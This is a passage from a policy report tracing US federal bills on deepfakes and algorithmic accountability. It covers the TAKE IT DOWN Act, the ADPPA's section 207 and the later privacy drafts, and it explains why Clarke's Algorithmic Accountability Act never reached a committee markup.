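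But the bill still relies on some broad terms. A maker would have to judge whether a reasonable person would recognize a clip as a joke and whether it tends to alter a policy debate. Asking the Attorney General first could take 30 days, which is too long for a joke about the previous night's debate. The exemption for federal employees also treats some speakers better than others, one of the faults Mendez found in AB 2839.

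Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, disagreed in testimony printed in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024). He argued that the First Amendment has never protected fraud or defamation, and that the law has long restricted harmful falsehoods that people take to be true. Waldman was speaking mainly about sexual deepfakes, where his argument is strongest. Mendez rejected the comparison to fraud and defamation for AB 2839 because that law required neither actual injury nor anyone's reliance on the falsehood. The labeling duty in Clarke's bill has the same weakness, since a tendency to cause harm is enough to trigger it. The criminal provisions look safer because they require fraud, a malicious purpose or a foreign government's involvement.

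The duties on platforms and toolmakers raise separate questions. Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove certain deepfakes of candidates, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the challengers defended that ruling in a March 2026 brief to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that the state law is overridden by Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Congress can change Section 230, so that argument would be a much smaller obstacle to a federal bill.

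The closest legal test of rules for toolmakers may come from Minnesota, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 to block a ban on "nudification" technology. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) called the ban overbroad and clearly unconstitutional. Section 3 of Clarke's bill is milder because it would regulate the tools without banning them.

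### The Deepfakes Report Act

A much more modest bill reached the same subcommittee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deepfakes Report Act of 2019* (2019) would have required the Department of Homeland Security to report every 18 months on how people make, use and detect deepfakes. Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, introduced it with one other Democrat and two Republicans. Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, led the Senate version, which had four sponsors from each party, according to BillTrack50's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019*. The Senate passed that version, and it went to the consumer protection subcommittee on October 29, 2019. It got no further and expired at the end of 2020.

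Although the subcommittee didn't act on the reporting duty, Congress enacted a very similar one in section 9004 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, with annual reports for five years. The duty fell on a government department and didn't require companies to change anything.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act moved through Congress in about four months. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025. The full Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 49 to 1 on April 8, and the House passed it 409 to 2 on April 28. President Trump signed it on May 19.

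The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that this ban took effect immediately. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal. Within 48 hours of a valid request, they must take down the image and any identical copies they know of. The law covers websites, apps and online services that host user-generated content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

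Under this law, a sexual deepfake is subject to removal even if it is labeled as fake, whereas Clarke's bill relies on labels. Platforms' duty begins when someone makes a request, so they don't have to search for deepfakes in general. The short deadline gives them a reason to delete lawful images without checking carefully.

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026 and opened a complaint website. The week before, its chairman had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The agency then warned 12 "nudify" sites that they appeared to lack the required removal process and that each violation could cost up to $53,088. In September it was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). None of these announcements mentions a lawsuit against a platform.

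Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported a 15-year prison sentence in a case involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims.

### Later deepfake bills

The law did not give victims a new federal right to sue. Aikey (2026) says the DEFIANCE Act is meant to fill that gap. The Senate passed the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in the 2026 session. It covers only sexual deepfakes, whereas Clarke's bill would also let people sue over other harmful deepfakes.

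The Deepfake Liability Act would require platforms to take steps against cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes to keep Section 230 protection. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it on December 1, 2025. Congress's official record of the bill lists a referral only to Energy and Commerce, and the bill tracker PolicySoup still showed it in committee in September 2026.

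The revised NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, has advanced further. Seven senators from each party support it, along with OpenAI, YouTube, Disney and the main US record industry association, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). Donaldson (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously sent it to the full Senate on June 18, 2026, the latest step on record. Three Republicans still raised First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

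### Why the narrower law passed

Scope is probably the most important difference. Clarke's bill covers sexual abuse, fraud, elections, foreign influence and ordinary reputational harm, and it would regulate people who make deepfakes, makers of deepfake tools, and platforms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with one kind of harm, which members of both parties already wanted to stop. At the 2024 Oversight hearing, the Republican chair, Nancy Mace, described her own bill to make sexual deepfakes a crime and her support for one by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. Even Szabo, who opposed broad rules, supported narrow bills on sexual deepfakes.

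Political deepfakes are more divisive. Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* observed in 2025 that Congress had left them largely untouched. At the same hearing, Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, accused Republicans of treating government work against election deepfakes as censorship. He said that Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, had subpoenaed the National Science Foundation about its research on detecting them. Clarke's 2023 bill, which went to Jordan's committee first, would have had Homeland Security run a program for platforms to warn one another about malicious deepfakes. Connolly's account was partisan, but the dispute hardly favored such a program. It can't explain why the 2019 and 2021 versions stalled under Democratic chairs.

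The drafting also affected which committees had jurisdiction. Clarke's bill would put its new crimes in the federal criminal code, which the Judiciary Committee oversees. The TAKE IT DOWN Act put its crime in the Communications Act, which Energy and Commerce oversees, so one committee could approve both the criminal ban and the removal duty.

Bipartisan sponsorship, the Senate's early vote and First Lady Melania Trump's support almost certainly helped too. Clarke's 2023 bill had one cosponsor, a fellow Democrat. But having sponsors from both parties and only one House committee to satisfy was not enough for the Deepfakes Report Act, which stalled in the subcommittee even after the Senate had passed it.

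## The privacy bill's algorithm rules, and why the separate bill saw no markup

The full Energy and Commerce Committee approved rules on algorithms as part of a privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), by a vote of 53 to 2 on July 20, 2022. The bill would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required the largest companies to assess their algorithms, but the House never voted on it. The committee's next privacy bill lost its algorithm rules while it was still a draft.

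Pallone introduced ADPPA on June 21, 2022, with McMorris Rodgers, Schakowsky and Bilirakis. The four were the senior Democrat and senior Republican on the full committee and on the subcommittee.

### What section 207 would have done

The algorithm rules are in section 207 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). The section begins by banning companies from collecting, processing or transferring personal data in a way that discriminates in the provision of goods or services by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. Companies could still use such data to test themselves for unlawful discrimination or to diversify their pool of applicants or customers. The ban would have applied to organizations of any size, including nonprofits and telephone companies. It didn't state whether unintended disparities would count as discrimination.

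The second part required impact assessments from "large data holders". The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the report on the bill, defines these as companies that meet all of the following tests in a year:

- They had gross revenues of at least $250 million.
- They handled data on more than 5 million people or devices, not counting data used only to take payments.
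- They handled sensitive data on more than 200,000 people or devices.

ADPPA would have required large data holders to assess any covered algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm", first within two years of enactment and then every year. It defined a covered algorithm as a process that uses machine learning, artificial intelligence or similarly complex techniques to make decisions about personal data or help people make them.

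Each assessment would describe the algorithm's design, purpose, training data and outputs, and judge whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The company would also explain how it was reducing potential harms, including harms to minors, unequal access to housing or credit, and disparate impact on protected groups. Clarke's bill would require the company to measure those disparities where the data allow, but section 207 didn't expressly require this.

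The third part applied to developers of any size. Anyone who knowingly developed a covered algorithm to help make a "consequential decision" would have to evaluate its design and training data before deploying it.

Companies would have had to send the complete assessment or evaluation to the FTC within 30 days of finishing it. Publishing a summary would have been optional. The FTC could have used what it received only to enforce ADPPA and existing consent orders. Since ADPPA included the ban on discrimination, an assessment that revealed discrimination could have become evidence against the company that wrote it.

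Section 207 had a large gap in its coverage of employment. ADPPA excluded information that an employer collects from job applicants and uses only for hiring, so it would mostly not have covered employers' résumé-screening software, one of the main targets of Clarke's bill.

ADPPA also touched on deepfakes, the subject of Clarke's other bill. Section 305 would have required the Commerce Department to publish a yearly report on "digital content forgeries", their harms and ways to detect them, but it would not have required labels.

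### What the 2022 markups changed

The subcommittee marked up ADPPA on June 23, 2022, two days after its introduction. *Moving Closer to a Federal Data Privacy Act*, by Pulliam, Spurgeon and colleagues, reports that members amended the assessment rules to require a statement of purpose, a detailed description of the data, and the test of necessity and proportionality. Members also debated whether assessments should cover political viewpoints. The final text included disparate impact by political party registration, probably because of that debate.

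*Marking Up Momentum*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, traces how the rules narrowed as the bill advanced. An early draft required assessments from every large data holder that used an algorithm. A later draft limited them to algorithms that "may cause potential harm", and the July text limited them to those posing a "consequential risk of harm". R Street considered this a compromise between assessing almost everything and assessing only important decisions, but noted that the meaning of "consequential risk" was unclear. The July text also dropped a stated preference for having outside auditors or researchers carry out the design evaluations.

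In July, the committee also cut the delay before individuals could sue from four years to two and exempted some small companies from those lawsuits. It voted 48 to 8 against an amendment from Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, that would have let states pass stricter laws.

Clarke's role is unclear. Clarke wasn't among the four original sponsors, and neither R Street nor Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel* mentions Clarke in its account of the July markup. The assessment rules resemble those in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but that doesn't prove the drafters took them from it.

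Schakowsky told reporters after the vote that she hoped the House would take up ADPPA the following week. California Democrats objected that the bill would override their state's privacy law, and Doris Matsui said she would not support it on the floor without more changes. The committee didn't file its report until December 30, four days before that Congress ended.

### How the two bills compare

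The table uses the 2025 Senate text of the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the version of ADPPA that the committee reported in 2022.

| | Algorithmic Accountability Act | ADPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies with more than $50 million in receipts, $250 million in equity value or data on 1 million people; some smaller suppliers | Companies of any size for the ban and design evaluations; large data holders for impact assessments |
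| What triggers a duty | Using or supplying an automated system for critical decisions | Handling personal data (ban); using an algorithm with a consequential risk of harm (assessment); developing one for consequential decisions (evaluation) |
| Is discrimination itself banned? | No, but companies must try to reduce serious harms they find | Yes, in the use of personal data |
| What the FTC receives | A summary before deployment and every year | The complete assessment or evaluation |
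| What the public sees | A searchable repository with limited details of each system | Nothing required; companies may publish a summary |
| Private lawsuits | None | Allowed for breaches of the ban, after two years, with an exemption for some small companies |
| State laws | Left in place | Displaced where ADPPA covers the same ground, except for civil rights laws, employee protections and other listed categories |

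Clarke's bill has stronger testing requirements and would cover many companies too small for ADPPA's annual assessments, but ADPPA has stronger remedies. Under ADPPA, a person who suffered discrimination could sue without waiting for the FTC or a state attorney general to act, but couldn't sue over a missing assessment.

The effect on state laws is harder to predict. ADPPA would have left state "civil rights laws" in place, but it didn't specify whether a law requiring audits of algorithms would count as one, so courts might have had to decide.

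### An example: a midsize lender

Suppose a lender that isn't a bank has $100 million in annual revenue and personal data on 2 million people. It builds its own software to approve or reject loan applications.

Under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the lender would be a covered entity because its revenue exceeds $50 million. Even with less revenue, it would be covered because it uses data on more than 1 million people to run the software. It would have to assess the software and the lending process around it, send the FTC a summary before deployment, and report again each year. If it found that the software rejected Black applicants more often, it would have to document the problem and try to correct it.

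Under ADPPA, the lender would not be a large data holder, because its revenue is below $250 million and it has data on fewer than 5 million people. It would therefore not have to conduct an annual assessment. Because it developed the software, it would still have to evaluate the design before deployment and send that evaluation to the FTC. If it had licensed the software instead, the vendor would generally have had this duty.

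The ban on discrimination would apply in either case, and rejected applicants could sue. But they might have trouble proving their claim, since the lender wouldn't have to publish anything or test the software every year. Under Clarke's bill, the FTC would receive regular evidence, but applicants could sue only under other laws, such as the existing federal ban on discrimination in lending.

One provision makes the ADPPA result less certain. Lenders that complied with the privacy rules of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial data, would automatically have satisfied ADPPA's "related requirements" for the data those rules cover. Section 207 probably wasn't one of those requirements, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley rules concern privacy. But the bill left this to FTC guidance, and lenders would have had a reason to argue that section 207 was included.

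### The American Privacy Rights Act

The committee tried again in 2024, under McMorris Rodgers, with a draft called the American Privacy Rights Act. The first version, from April, had rules on civil rights and algorithms much like ADPPA's, with reports going to the FTC. Under the May version, companies would instead hire certified independent auditors or send their own assessments to a Commerce Department agency, according to an analysis by Brandon Pugh and Steven Ward quoted in the R Street Institute's *House Energy and Commerce panel advances draft privacy bill*. The May version also replaced a list of five harms, two of them about disparate impact, with a definition of "consequential decision".

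The subcommittee approved the draft in May 2024. In June, before the full committee's markup, committee leaders released a version without the civil rights and algorithm sections. Axios reported that this version dropped the ban on discriminatory uses of data, the impact assessments and the design evaluations. It also removed the right to opt out of consequential decisions by algorithms, according to Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*.

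Axios suggested that the cut may have been meant to satisfy Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, who didn't want the bill to regulate AI. It didn't quote Scalise as asking for the change.

The algorithm rules were one source of trouble for the bill, but removing them was not enough to get it through. The committee's leaders canceled the markup shortly afterward. The law firm Akin Gump attributed the cancellation to Republican opposition to private lawsuits, which the draft still allowed. Pallone called it "outrageous" that Republican leaders had interfered with the committee's work. McMorris Rodgers said only that the committee would continue to pursue privacy rights.

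### The 2026 Republican privacy bill

Guthrie set up a privacy working group in February 2025. *SECURE Data Act*, by Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, traces the current House privacy bill, H.R. 8413, to that group. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the bill in April 2026 with eight other Republicans and no Democrats.

The algorithm rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) are much weaker than ADPPA's. The bill would require companies to tell people about certain automated decisions in advance and let them opt out, but only when the decision denies health care, rental housing or a job and no human reviews, oversees or takes part in it. A company might therefore avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result. The job provision may also do little, because the bill's definition of a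 consumer excludes people acting in an employment context.

The bill forbids processing data in violation of federal discrimination law, a ban that adds no new protected group or type of discrimination. Unlike many state privacy laws, the bill does not require data protection impact assessments, according to Wiley's *SECURE Data Act*.

The lender in the example would have no obligations under this bill, which exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026) notes that a companion bill, H.R. 8398, would set data rules for those institutions.

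The SECURE Data Act would also displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Unlike ADPPA, it makes no exception for civil rights laws. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported that Pallone told the subcommittee on June 3, 2026, that the bill would invalidate state laws on civil rights, wiretapping and children's online safety. Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee again, argued that the mix of 22 state privacy laws confuses businesses and leaves people in other states unprotected. Joyce said his group wanted a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans", whereas ADPPA had the support of leaders of both parties from the start.

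### Why Clarke's algorithm bill had no markup

No chair appears to have explained publicly why the Algorithmic Accountability Act never had a markup. At the 2022 hearing, the Republican leaders called for a comprehensive privacy law and more study of AI, but they were in the minority and couldn't have stopped a markup. The explanations below are inferences from the bills' timing and content.

The privacy bill, ADPPA, is the most convincing explanation for why Clarke's bill got no markup in 2022. In March, Schakowsky hoped for a vote on the bills from that month's hearing. By June she was cosponsoring ADPPA, which already included algorithm assessments and had the support of both parties' committee leaders. A separate markup of Clarke's bill would have taken time and reopened a subject on which those leaders had just compromised. This doesn't explain the lack of a markup in 2019 and 2020,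 before ADPPA existed.

The lack of Republican cosponsors probably mattered throughout. Democrats could have approved the bill in committee on their own from 2019 to 2022, but Republicans controlled the Senate in 2019 and 2020, and most bills still needed some Republican votes there in 2022. The chairs therefore had reason to spend markup time on bills with a better chance of passing. Clarke also had no version of the bill pending in 2021, which reduced the time available for a markup.

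When Republicans took over the House in 2023, they gained control of the committee's schedule, which made a markup of a bill with only Democratic sponsors much less likely. The subcommittee, under a Republican chair, still approved algorithm rules in the May 2024 privacy draft, a bill that Republicans wanted for other reasons.

Since 2025, the committee's interest in preempting state AI laws has created a more direct conflict. In May 2025 the full committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of the Republican budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. Two months later Clarke introduced H.R. 5511, which would impose new federal duties on companies without preempting state laws. It would not have satisfied Republicans who wanted fewer AI rules or a single national standard. This helps explain why the committee did not act on the 2025 bill,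 but not why it did not act on the earlier ones.

In December 2025 the subcommittee marked up a different algorithm bill, H.R. 6253, which concerns people's choice over the algorithms that rank their online feeds. Such a bill can appeal to members worried about social media without requiring lenders, landlords or employers to look for discrimination. The committee has also kept working on children's online safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) described a June 2026 agreement that added privacy and data broker provisions to address Democratic concerns. Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reported that in September an Energy and Commerce subcommittee advanced a revised bill from Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, that would require parental consent in place of a social media ban for children. So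 the committee had time for technology bills in this Congress, but Clarke's wasn't among its priorities.

Most bills never reach a markup, so the lack of one needs less explanation than a canceled markup or a failed vote would. The evidence fits a combination of causes that changed over time better than any single cause.

### The position in December 2026

Clarke has a second algorithm bill before the committee, the AI Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), which she introduced in December 2025. Like ADPPA, it would ban discriminatory uses of algorithms in important decisions. It would also require independent audits, which are a stronger check than the Algorithmic Accountability Act has.

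Both bills and the SECURE Data Act will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress acts first. The party that wins the House majority in the November 2026 election will choose the committee's next chair and hold most of its seats. Democratic control would remove one obstacle to a markup, and Pallone, as the committee's senior Democrat, would be the natural candidate for chair. But he was chair in 2019 and 2022, when earlier versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act received no markup.
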